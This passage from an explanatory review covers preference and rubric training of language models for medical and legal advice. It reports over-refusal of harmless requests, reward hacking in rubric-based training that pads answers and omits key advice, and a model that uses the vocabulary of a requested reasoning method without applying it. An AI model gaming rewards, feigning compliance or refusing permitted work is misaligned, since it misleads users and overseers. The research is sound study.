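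The researchers fine-tuned the model on the records, with reasoning written by a language model. Six cases, for which two senior physicians had prepared the reasoning, served as its guide. The researchers then tried three ways to improve the fine-tuned model: DPO, GRPO, and adding written treatment guidance to the prompt. The GRPO reward covered four of the five outputs, but not the initial diagnosis or the reasoning.

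| Accuracy | Fine-tuned | DPO | GRPO | Guidance in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| Average of infertility type, treatment and protocol | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least partly right | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Initial diagnosis, fully right | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% | 16.1% |

GRPO was the most accurate overall, but it beat the fine-tuned model by less than half a percentage point on average and did slightly worse on the protocol and the dose. DPO's performance on the initial diagnosis fell sharply.

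Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length of the responses, because the large amount of text shared by both members of a pair dilutes the signal. The way they built the pairs suggests another explanation. Instead of having clinicians compare responses, they always preferred the one based on the hospital record and rejected the fine-tuned model's own, even in the 300 cases, out of 1,678, where the model had got both the treatment and the protocol right. The model's diagnoses were also usually at least partly right. DPO therefore probably pushed the model away from many correct diagnoses just because their wording differed from the record's. If so, the problem lies more with these pairs than with comparisons in general.

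Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each response came from. They rated the responses from the fine-tuned and GRPO versions, and chose the best from those two and a third based on the treating doctor's original decision. They chose the fine-tuned model's response in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2% and the one based on the doctor's decision in 22.7%. Yet they found hallucinations, meaning irrelevant or invented information, in 18.6% of the fine-tuned model's responses, compared with 15.0% of GRPO's.

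On a scale of 1 to 5, the fine-tuned model scored 4.17 for reasoning and the GRPO model scored 4.08. For the feasibility of the treatment plan, the scores were 4.21 and 4.09. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the two models did not differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy. Yet the choices favored the fine-tuned model by almost two to one. Someone who saw only those choices might think it was far better, which is the loss of information that Zhao and colleagues describe.

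### Whether clinicians saw quality or fluency

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO improved the answers but made the reasoning worse. That is plausible, since the reward did not encourage orderly reasoning. The raters were specialists, and the feasibility of a treatment plan is a question of substance.

But the fine-tuned model had also learned to imitate a smooth clinical narrative, and the specialists who rated its responses might have mistaken this for better thinking. They preferred its responses even though they found more invented or irrelevant material in them. The study reports no significance test for the difference in hallucinations. It also did not control for length or style, and nobody checked the reasoning step by step, so the result doesn't show why the specialists preferred the fine-tuned model.

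In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked their own questions and compared responses from two unnamed models, producing 1,571 preferences. They gave reasons for only 153 of these preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Preferred responses were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others.

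Adjusting for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations barely changed the ranking of the 12 models (the correlation between the adjusted and unadjusted ratings was 0.96), so clinicians' choices seem to reflect something beyond presentation. But bold text and lists did significantly affect those choices, and a model trained on them could learn to use more of both. This bias may therefore matter more in training than in ranking finished models.

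*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 clinical comparisons. Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.7% of the variation in preference that its measures could explain, and accuracy and harmlessness accounted for 48.3%. In urology, length, clarity and completeness accounted for 66.4%. The paper treats this as evidence of a "fluency trap", but it counts completeness as a surface feature. A doctor who marks down a response for leaving out a patient's kidney function is judging its clinical content rather than its style.

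### Comparing legal answers

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can pick the better of two responses. Its 1,331 pairs cover tasks in Chinese law, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, and a program or a language model scored the responses. The researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in score, and five master's students in law checked them. The researchers kept only the pairs where the student agreed with the automatic scoring about which response was better.

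The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the right response in 86.85% of pairs, or 91.81% when it also saw a reference answer. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with one another about 79% of the time and with the automatic preference about 80%. The researchers had already removed the pairs on which the student and the automatic score disagreed, so these figures don't show that Claude judges legal work better than people do. Even on the clearer cases that remained, Claude was wrong on about one pair in eight without a reference answer.

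The reference answer helped most when there was a definite result to match. It raised Claude's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on decisions such as predicting a criminal sentence, but by only 2.0 points on legal analysis and 2.8 on drafting. A judge that needs a reference answer, as RADO's reward model does, will be of little use on disputed questions.

A high score is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Huang and colleagues told annotators to judge mainly the final output and to compare the reasoning only if the outputs were close in quality. Annotators could therefore prefer a response with the right sentence and a bad argument to one with a good argument and a slightly wrong sentence. The preferred responses were also a third longer on average, so a reward model trained on similar pairs might partly learn to favour length.

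Training a judge on more comparisons helped less than giving it the reference answer. The researchers trained judges based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 39,000 legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled. Without this training, the model scored 75.7%. Training it to give each response a single score lowered this to 73.0%, while training it to write out its judgement raised it to 79.0%. Giving the untrained model the reference answer raised its score to 82.3%.

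### Omissions that a comparison cannot reveal

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) examines what good-looking clinical responses leave out. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and an ideal answer to each, from which they derived 184 rubric criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the cases, and experts marked which criteria each response met.

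| Criteria | Number | Met, from worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions on format | 8 | 87.5% (all three) |
| Style | 5 | 100% (all three) |
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% to 42.3% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% to 44.8% |
| All critical criteria | 108 | 32.4% to 41.7% |

All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one case, a patient had been admitted with heart failure, and a blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. None of the models used this as evidence that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid. In another, a pregnant woman had asthma and dangerously high blood pressure. The models ruled out the drug labetalol because it can narrow the airways, but they should have asked how severe her asthma was and weighed the risk against the drug's benefit.

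The sample is too small to support general failure rates. The researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, and the pregnancy case alone accounts for 33 of the 55 shared failures. Ismail and colleagues describe an "inversion of clinical priority" because the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria, but there were only ten trivial criteria. The models met criteria of weight 3 and 4 about as rarely as critical ones, so most of the clinical content may simply have been hard.

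Ismail and colleagues argue that a comparison would probably have missed these failures, because all three models wrote fluent and plausible responses. They did not test this, but no test is needed for the failures the models shared. If neither response weighs the risks of labetalol, the obstetrician's choice between them cannot teach a model to do so. DPO changes the probability of text in the two responses, and the missing sentence appears in neither. A rubric has a separate item for weighing those risks, so it reveals the omission even if every response shares it.

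A rubric can identify an omission that GRPO doesn't correct, because a criterion that every response in a group fails has no effect on the training. If a model weighs the risks of labetalol in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight will contain such an attempt only about 8% of the time. To teach a point that the model almost never makes, someone would have to write a good example and fine-tune the model on it. The rubric would at least show where an example is needed.

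### Objections to rubrics

A rubric's reward is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria that a response meets, so easy points can make up for a serious failure. Suppose a rubric for a baby with a fever has ten equally weighted criteria, six about urgent care and four about care at home. A response that meets every criterion except sending the baby to hospital scores 0.9, while one that meets all six criteria for urgent care but only one for home care scores 0.7.

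*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in a small Qwen model trained on medical rubrics with GRPO and summed scores. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed were important. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

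The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how each change affected the reward. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

To fix this, they group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. In the fever example, the response that omits the hospital would drop from 0.9 to 0.4, while the other would score 0.6. RADO multiplies its reasoning and answer scores for a similar reason. The researchers also added a condition to each group that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Together these changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason may be that the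 group scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing others.

Rubrics also tend to list what a response should contain rather than what it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied rewarded including something, while only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent.

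One study compared a model before and after training on medical rubrics. AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges that compared the responses without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges without a rubric caught errors and padding that the rubrics had missed. All the judges were language models, so doctors might not have agreed with them.

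The model that applies the rubric can also make errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak checker in medical training, a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. For example, a trace that includes checking kidney function but omits adjusting the dose might pass.

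Longer answers still have an advantage when judges score with a rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges gave higher rubric scores to medical answers that were twice as long, even after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. This is a correlation, and the longer answers may have met more criteria. But a developer who switches from comparisons to rubrics to avoid length bias may find that much of it remains.

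Someone also has to write good criteria. Huang and colleagues asked AI judges to write a brief rubric before comparing two legal responses. This made little difference for most judges, and one judge's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the specific legal issues. Lawyers would probably write better rubrics, but writing one for every question takes time.

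A rubric's numerical score supplies the information that Zhao and colleagues found missing from rankings only if it reflects how much each response is worth. In the diabetes example, a rubric that gave the kidney check the same weight as a reminder to exercise could still favour strategy A. Clinicians have to decide that no amount of good lifestyle advice makes up for a missed kidney check, and developers have to design the reward accordingly.

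## Making the preferences themselves open to inspection

A rubric at least shows its criteria and their weights, whereas preference pairs show only which responses won. Suppose a law firm trains a model on 10,000 of its partners' choices between memos, and the model then tends to advise clients to settle. The partners may have thought settling was usually wise, or they may have liked shorter memos, which happened to recommend settling. Nobody recorded their reasons, and no auditor can read them in the model's weights. People who mark preference pairs don't have to give reasons, unlike judges, whose reasons an appeal court can examine.

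Replacing the partners with an LLM judge doesn't solve this. A developer can rerun the judge and get a verdict again, but Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that this doesn't show which intermediate decision produced the verdict. To make preferences open to inspection, researchers have tried recording how each label came about, translating a learned preference model into words, and stating priorities in the reasoning.

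### Recording how each label was derived

In Lyu and Rahmani's method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, a language model describes the responses but does not choose between them. They designed it for teaching a model when to refuse a request. It has four steps:

1. A language model records six attributes of the request: its topic, whether it is framed as study, history or fiction, whether it asks how to do something, and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions.
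2. The language model records four attributes of each response, including whether it refuses and whether it contains useful information.
3. Eight written rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response.
4. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response wins. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

Six of the eight rules fit in a small table.

| Request | Verdict on a refusal | Verdict on a useful answer |
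|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks how to do something | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, does not ask how | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |

Under the other two rules, an answer with no useful content counts as partial compliance, and a refusal that directs someone at risk of self-harm to help is usually justified. The ranking, from best to worst, is helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

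In one recorded case, a user asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The first response discussed some examples, and the second declined. The topic was harmless, so the first counted as helpful compliance, the second counted as unjustified refusal, and the first ranked higher. Someone who disagrees can say whether the mistake is in the topic, the description of a response, the rule or the ranking.

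Lyu and Rahmani used the 465 pairs that the method labelled, out of 481, to train Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model, with DPO. After training, the model refused 40.8% of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic requests, down from 86.1%. On 443 of the pairs, they also tried labels from the same language model acting as an ordinary judge. The trained model then refused 45.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 40.5% using the rules, with no detectable difference for toxic requests. The pairs had been selected using the rules, so this comparison doesn't show that rules are generally better than a judge. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so the refusal rates don't measure whether the other answers were useful or safe.

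In 346 of the 465 pairs, the losing response came from a model that had been told to be extremely cautious. Training might therefore have taught Gemma to avoid that style of writing rather than to follow the rules. The records explain the labels and let an auditor find this pattern, but the auditor cannot tell from the weights which of the two Gemma learned.

### Why a reproducible label can be wrong

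Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels from the stored attributes without running the language model again. This shows that the records match the training data, but the attributes may still be wrong.

Six people annotated 200 requests to check the language model's request attributes. The model returned usable output for 192. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, where it wrote messages of support instead of listing attributes. For the usable outputs, it agreed with the most common human answer 94% of the time on whether a request asked how to do something, but only 76% of the time on whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. The model labeled 43 requests as asking for such instructions when the people did not.

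One can use the records to work out how much such an error matters. Changing "asks for step-by-step instructions" from yes to no reversed only 2 of the 109 affected labels, because almost all those requests also asked how to do something, which has the same effect under the rules. Changing the topic from sensitive to harmless reversed 90 of 183 labels.

In an earlier version, the language model reread the request with each response. For 291 of the 481 pairs, it described the same request in two ways. Having the model read each request only once reversed 65 of the 465 labels. Both versions are reproducible, but at most one can be right about each of those 65 pairs. Using other language models to describe the requests reversed 40 labels in one test and 46 in another. Nobody checked the response attributes or the final labels against human judgement.

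The rules can also be wrong. The instructions to the language model classify pharmacology and drugs as sensitive, even when the question is innocent, so a doctor who asks how to adjust a metformin dose for a patient with poor kidney function counts as making a sensitive request for a method. Under the rules, refusing her is justified and answering her is harmful, so training would favour the refusal. Auditors who recomputed this label would all get the same wrong result. But a doctor who read the table above could find the fault in a few minutes and ask for a new rule, which she could not do if she had only a judge's verdict.

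### Putting a learned preference model into words

Writing rules in advance requires someone to know what matters. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) instead starts from people's choices and describes what a model has inferred from them.

Their method addresses the ambiguity in the law firm example, where two options differ in several ways and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. For many pairs of options, a language model first suggests reasons for choosing each one, then groups the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. The researchers then match each dimension to a direction in the embedding space, where a list of 4,096 numbers represents each option.

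A person's preferences become one weight θ per dimension. If *d* is the difference between options A and B on a dimension, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ₁*d*₁ + θ₂*d*₂ + … )

After each choice, the person sees the model's main inferences in plain words and can correct them. The final weights have to fit the choices while staying close to the corrections.

Suppose a partner prefers a memo that scores 2 points higher for brevity and 1 point higher for answering the other side's arguments. From this choice alone, the model gives brevity twice as much weight as answering arguments. It would then predict that she prefers a memo that is 1 point better on brevity to one that is 1 point better on answering arguments. If she deletes the inference that she likes brevity, and the fitting gives her correction enough weight, the model will predict the opposite.

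Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments with people recruited online. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. Some saw no inferences, some could keep or delete them, and some could move them along a five-level scale. The table shows how much better the model predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

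| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-delete corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding corrections on a five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains were statistically significant. Corrections helped less as the model saw more choices.

People in the film group clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, although the corrections had not made the model more accurate (the film result was −0.7 points). The comparison is inexact because the summaries used settings fixed beforehand, while the researchers tuned the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards. Even so, auditors have reason to treat a person's approval of a summary as weak evidence that it is right.

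### What the experiments leave open about experts

No doctors or lawyers took part as experts, and the tasks were unlike medical or legal work. People know best which film they want to watch, but a doctor's comparison of treatments is supposed to reflect whether they are safe, and she can be wrong about that. Her corrections might help a model predict her choices while preserving her mistakes.

A doctor may also not know why she chose a response. Bold text and lists influenced clinicians' choices in MedArena, but few clinicians would say they value bold text. If a doctor deleted the inference that she values it, the model might predict her choices less well, but it could be a better guide for training because it would reflect the standard she meant to apply. The experiments did not test this, because they measured success by how well the model predicted people's choices.

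The method also worked less well on text written by language models. In a test without participants, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation between responses, whereas 10 dimensions captured about 15% for dilemmas and films. The dimensions for responses included conciseness, structure and clarity. A doctor can't correct a dimension such as "checks kidney function before prescribing" if the language model never proposes it.

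### How arguments attack and defeat each other

Computational argumentation makes the preferences part of the reasoning. A program receives a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. It first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The accepted arguments are called the grounded extension.

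If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the program accepts neither. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) settles some disputes by choosing the larger set of compatible arguments. That seems a poor rule for a court, because a party could win by splitting one argument into three.

In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon offers a better way to choose between conflicting arguments. Each argument promotes a value, such as fairness or legal certainty, and someone ranks the values. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value. Two people can then agree on all the arguments and still reach different results because they rank the values differently.

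### Reversing one priority in a contract dispute

Suppose a supplier did extra work and claims payment for it. The contract requires notice of such claims within 14 days, and the supplier gave notice on day 20. There are three arguments:

- Payment: the contract entitles the supplier to be paid for extra work that the buyer ordered. This promotes certainty, meaning that parties can rely on the contract's terms.
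- Deadline: the claim is barred because the notice was late. This also promotes certainty, and it attacks the payment argument.
- Knowledge: the buyer's engineer watched the work from the first day, so the late notice did no harm. This promotes fairness, and it attacks the deadline argument.

| Higher priority | Does knowledge defeat deadline? | Does deadline defeat payment? | Accepted arguments | Result |
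|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | No | Yes | Knowledge, deadline | Claim fails |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes, but deadline is itself rejected | Knowledge, payment | Supplier is paid |

Reversing the priority reverses the outcome, and the table shows why. The program accepts in both cases that the engineer knew about the work, but the priority determines whether this knowledge is enough to overcome the deadline. The losing party can therefore see that they could win by disputing either the facts or the priority. An appeal court could ask directly whether certainty should come first in a case like this.

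The stated priority is also guaranteed to be the one that determined the result, because the program uses it to calculate that result. There is no such guarantee if a language model only writes out these arguments in a reasoning trace.

A ranking of values should not decide questions of fact, however. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a customer sues a bank for a refund. His argument that someone hacked his account promotes customer protection, while the bank's argument that he carelessly shared his login details promotes due diligence. The two arguments attack each other, so a court that ranked customer protection higher would accept that the hacking took place, when it should decide that on the evidence.

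### Ranking what matters in past cases

*Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to past cases. Its method, AA-CBR-P, treats each past case as an argument for its outcome. A case can attack another with a different outcome if it has all of that case's features and at least one more. The method ignores past cases with features that the new case lacks.

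Gould and colleagues give the example of a patient who exercises, eats well and has an infection. The program assumes poor health by default. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health, so that case overrides the default. Another past patient had an infection and was in poor health, but that case cannot override the first because neither includes all the other's features. The program therefore predicts good health. If a clinician ranks infection above exercise and diet, the infection case can override the exercise case, and the program returns to its default prediction of poor health.

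The researchers proved that the method respects such priorities in a specific sense. It finds the relevant past cases closest to the new case on the most important features, and if these all had the same outcome, it predicts that outcome. The proof assumes that past cases with identical features never had different outcomes, an assumption that real medical records will often violate.

The researchers tested the method on data from a clinical study of people with a brain tumour, who wore activity sensors on their wrists and filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. The task was to predict whether the disease was progressing, which was usually determined from the next MRI scan. The researchers prioritised changes in activity over changes in the questionnaire answers. Of the 110 data points from 31 patients, they used 60 for training and 50 for testing.

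| Method | Accuracy | Share of progressing cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 72% | 63% |
| Three most similar past cases | 68% | 50% |
| Argumentation without priorities | 72% | 64% |
| Argumentation with a simpler form of priorities | 60% | 57% |
| AA-CBR-P | 78% | 79% |

Adding the number of earlier progressions raised AA-CBR-P's accuracy to 80%, compared with 75% for the decision tree. The gains are promising but small, since a difference of 6 percentage points is only three test cases. The paper also does not report whether any patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. It reports no test with the questionnaires ranked above the activity data, so the results don't show that the chosen priority was the better one. The 60% result shows that adding priorities in the wrong way can be worse than leaving them out.

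### Who sets the priorities

Gould and colleagues chose the priorities in the tumour study, and Lyu and Rahmani chose the ranking of verdicts. Those choices are reasonable in an experiment, but a vendor that ranked certainty above fairness in every contract dispute would be deciding a legal question for all its customers.

In law, some priorities come from precedent. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe representing a past case as a rule for each side and a third rule that gives one side's rule priority over the other's. Precedent provides no priority if no court has decided between the two rules, and priorities can become outdated as legislation and values change. In medicine, the patient may have the best claim to set some priorities. One person with atrial fibrillation may fear a stroke most, while another may be more afraid of bleeding.

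*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes accepting only the arguments that survive under every person's own assessment of the values. If two arbitrators ranked certainty and fairness differently in the contract dispute, only the knowledge argument would survive. They would agree that the engineer knew about the work but disagree about whether the supplier should be paid. The method identifies the point of disagreement, but someone still has to decide the case.

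The framework also lets each person set how strongly something must affect a value before it counts. A simple ranking has no such threshold, so the ranking in the contract example treats notice that is six days late the same as notice that is a year late. A lawyer might well think that fairness should excuse the six-day delay but not the year-long one.

### Turning documents into facts

The priorities can be applied only after someone has identified the facts and arguments. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) note in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* that extracting the relevant factors from large numbers of long cases takes a lot of effort. New cases can also raise factors that nobody has listed.

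The researchers therefore had language models do the extraction. For each past case, a model decides whether the case is relevant and which of the new case's factors it contains. An argumentation program then works out the result. On invented credit card applications with up to ten factors, this method did better than giving a language model all the cases in a single prompt, but only when the new case had many factors. The applications were also easier to read than real documents such as patient notes or contract files, because the researchers kept a description only if a language model could recover exactly the intended factors from it.

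In the contract dispute, a language model might misread an email and record that the engineer knew about the work when he did not. If fairness ranked first, the program would then award payment through valid steps. An auditor could catch the error by comparing the recorded fact with the email, which is much easier than inspecting the model's weights. But someone has to make that comparison, and Lyu and Rahmani's results suggest that such errors are common.

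### What accuracy is lost

The studies give little sign of a large loss of accuracy, but their comparisons are narrow. Wojtowicz and colleagues' ten named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the ten unnamed ones that capture the most variation between options. Every model in that comparison had only ten dimensions, so it doesn't show how well a model using the whole embedding would have predicted choices. Gould and colleagues compared AA-CBR-P only with other simple methods.

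*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that adding readable features can improve reward models. Adding response length, toxicity, similarity to the question and signs of refusal raised the models' AUROC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a public set of human preferences. But the models also kept their unreadable representations of the text, so an auditor who could see the four added features still would not know what else had influenced a score.

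None of these studies includes the comparison a hospital or law firm would need, in which an inspectable method and a current large model are tested on the same real cases and experts check both the answers and the extracted facts.

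## Correcting a reasoning step and making the correction last

A doctor who finds a wrong step in a model's reasoning needs the right advice for her current patient and a way to keep the model from repeating the mistake with the next one. For the current patient, she can edit the reasoning trace and run the model again. That edit does not change the model's weights, so preventing the mistake in later cases requires a stored correction or further training.

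### Editing one case

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, built a tool that lets people edit a model's trace as they would edit a document with tracked changes. It works like this:

1. A program compares the original and edited traces, and separates the text before the edit, the edit itself and the text after it.
2. The program trims filler from the text before the edit and masks its numbers, puts the edit in bold, and deletes what follows apart from any headings.
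3. A language model condenses the result.
4. The original model receives the question and the condensed trace in a fresh session, then writes new reasoning and a new answer.

In early tests, Zhou and colleagues found that a model given its old text with only one step changed tended to write the old, mistaken continuation again. The trimming and rewording are meant to prevent this.

They compared editing with the usual method of sending a follow-up message that explains the mistake. The table shows the share of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions for which a Qwen model got both the reasoning and the answer right.

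| Method | No correction | One round of correction | Up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | 54.2% | 65.2% | 80.4% |
| Edited trace | 54.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |

They also measured how often a reasoning step came out right after someone tried to correct it. Editing raised this rate from 55.2% to 72.2% in mathematics and from 45.4% to 62.6% in biology. Editing therefore works better than arguing with the model, but more than a quarter of the corrections still failed even in the best subject.

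A language model, rather than a person, supplied the feedback for most of these corrections by comparing each response with a reference solution. On 200 hard problems, the tested model reached the right answer within four rounds 150 times with the language model's feedback and 172 times with students' feedback, so the language model seems a fair substitute for students. But a doctor has no reference solution for her patient, and she may know that a step is wrong without knowing what should replace it. Editing may also matter less than precise guidance. In a separate comparison, another method that lets people intervene during the reasoning reached 96.1% after five rounds, against 96.8% for Deep Interaction.

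Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit as faithfully as a correct one and then justify it. If a doctor mistakenly deletes diabetes from the stroke trace, the model may lower the score to 1 and justify the wrong score. A hospital could reduce this risk by checking each edit against the chart before running the model again. The method also needs a visible trace, which rules out models whose vendors return only a summary.

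### When a model keeps its own method

Some corrections change the kind of reasoning a model uses rather than a single fact. For example, a lawyer might tell a model to apply a notice clause to the dates instead of guessing what the parties intended. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such instructions, but they did not test what happens when someone edits a reasoning step. They told models to use deduction (applying a rule), induction (inferring a rule from examples) or abduction (finding the best explanation). Each problem suited only one of these, and the instruction often named a different one.

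The models ignored the instruction and used the kind of reasoning that suited the problem in 43.5% of responses, and followed an unsuitable instruction in 18.6%. When the instruction and the problem called for different kinds of reasoning, the models therefore chose the one that suited the problem about 70% of the time.

Models were usually more accurate when they used suitable reasoning than when they followed an unsuitable instruction. On one logic test, the difference was 20 to 40 percentage points. These figures do not predict how often a model would ignore a doctor's sound edit, because such an edit, unlike those instructions, suits the problem.

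More worryingly, a model can appear to follow an instruction about how to reason without doing so. The researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to use abduction to decide whether Missoula is in Montana. The model wrote about finding the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but it took the answer from a premise that stated it outright. A lawyer who asks for a strict reading of a clause could likewise get an answer that uses the vocabulary of a strict reading without giving one.

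Qwen models followed the instructions less often with their built-in thinking mode switched on. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that in mathematics, too, longer traces and training for reasoning often made models worse at following users' constraints.

Tan, Valentino and colleagues increased compliance with a required kind of reasoning by up to 29% by adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity as it wrote. But the 7-billion-weight model they studied most closely sometimes followed the required reasoning at the expense of the answer's format. To use this method, a hospital would also need to run its own copy of the model.

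### Why an edit may change nothing

A model can reach its answer through its written reasoning or directly from the question. Editing the written reasoning affects only the first route. If the answer comes directly from the question, the model can continue coherently from a step that a doctor has corrected and still give the same advice as before.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the two routes separately. To measure the first, they kept the question the same but replaced the trace with one written for a slightly different question. For example, a model has to decide whether the Greek god Poseidon is similar to the Roman god Vulcan, but the trace discusses Neptune, another sea god. The influence of the trace is then

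indirect effect = accuracy with the right trace − accuracy with the replaced trace

A large effect means the answer depends on the trace. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, changed its answer only 30% of the time.

Training on human preferences may make this worse. On school mathematics problems, the indirect effect was 27.5 points for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 1.4 points for the chat version, which was further trained on human feedback. Paul and colleagues suggest that such training may make models rely less on their traces. The evidence is mixed, because ChatGPT also had this kind of training and its indirect effect on the same problems was 57.8 points. A low score can also mean that a model corrected the bad trace, as GPT-4 sometimes did.

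Deep Interaction partly avoids the problem by adding the edit to the model's prompt in bold. The model may then treat the edit as a user instruction, even if the same sentence would have had little effect in its own reasoning.

### Training the answer to follow the trace

Paul and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link, with a system of two small models called FRODO. The first model writes the reasoning. It learned through DPO to prefer correct traces to irrelevant ones and to counterfactual ones, which lead to a different answer. The second model reads the question and the trace, then answers. Part of its training rewards it for giving the wrong answer when the trace is wrong:

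loss = −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual trace)

Preference pairs taught FRODO to write better reasoning, but a separate training loss accounted for much of the increase in how strongly its answers depended on that reasoning. On general knowledge questions, the indirect effect, which measures this dependence, was 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.6 for one version of FRODO without the separate loss, and 39.9 with it.

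**Measuring the effect of each step.** Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, automated the search for steps that matter. Their program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from the same field, rewritten to match the style of the trace. The model then writes the rest of the reasoning again. The step's score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

score = log P(answer | question, original trace) − log P(answer | question, altered trace)

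If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A score of 0 means the step made no difference. The researchers kept altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because below 0.5 the model had usually ignored the false step or recovered from it, and above 8 the text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tuned the model on what it had written after the false step, but not on the false step itself. They also trained it on the correct final answers to preserve its accuracy.

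Qwen3-8B's average score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.58 to 1.33, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for any model. That seems wrong for Mistral-7B, which fell from 50% to 41% on the same problems, with margins of error that do not overlap. When the researchers left out the correct answers, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

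**Penalising an unchanged answer.** Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, built the test into training. A small editing model breaks the trace, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and a checker confirms that the reasoning is no longer valid. Training then minimises

total loss = ordinary loss − λ × *D*(*p* ‖ *p*′)

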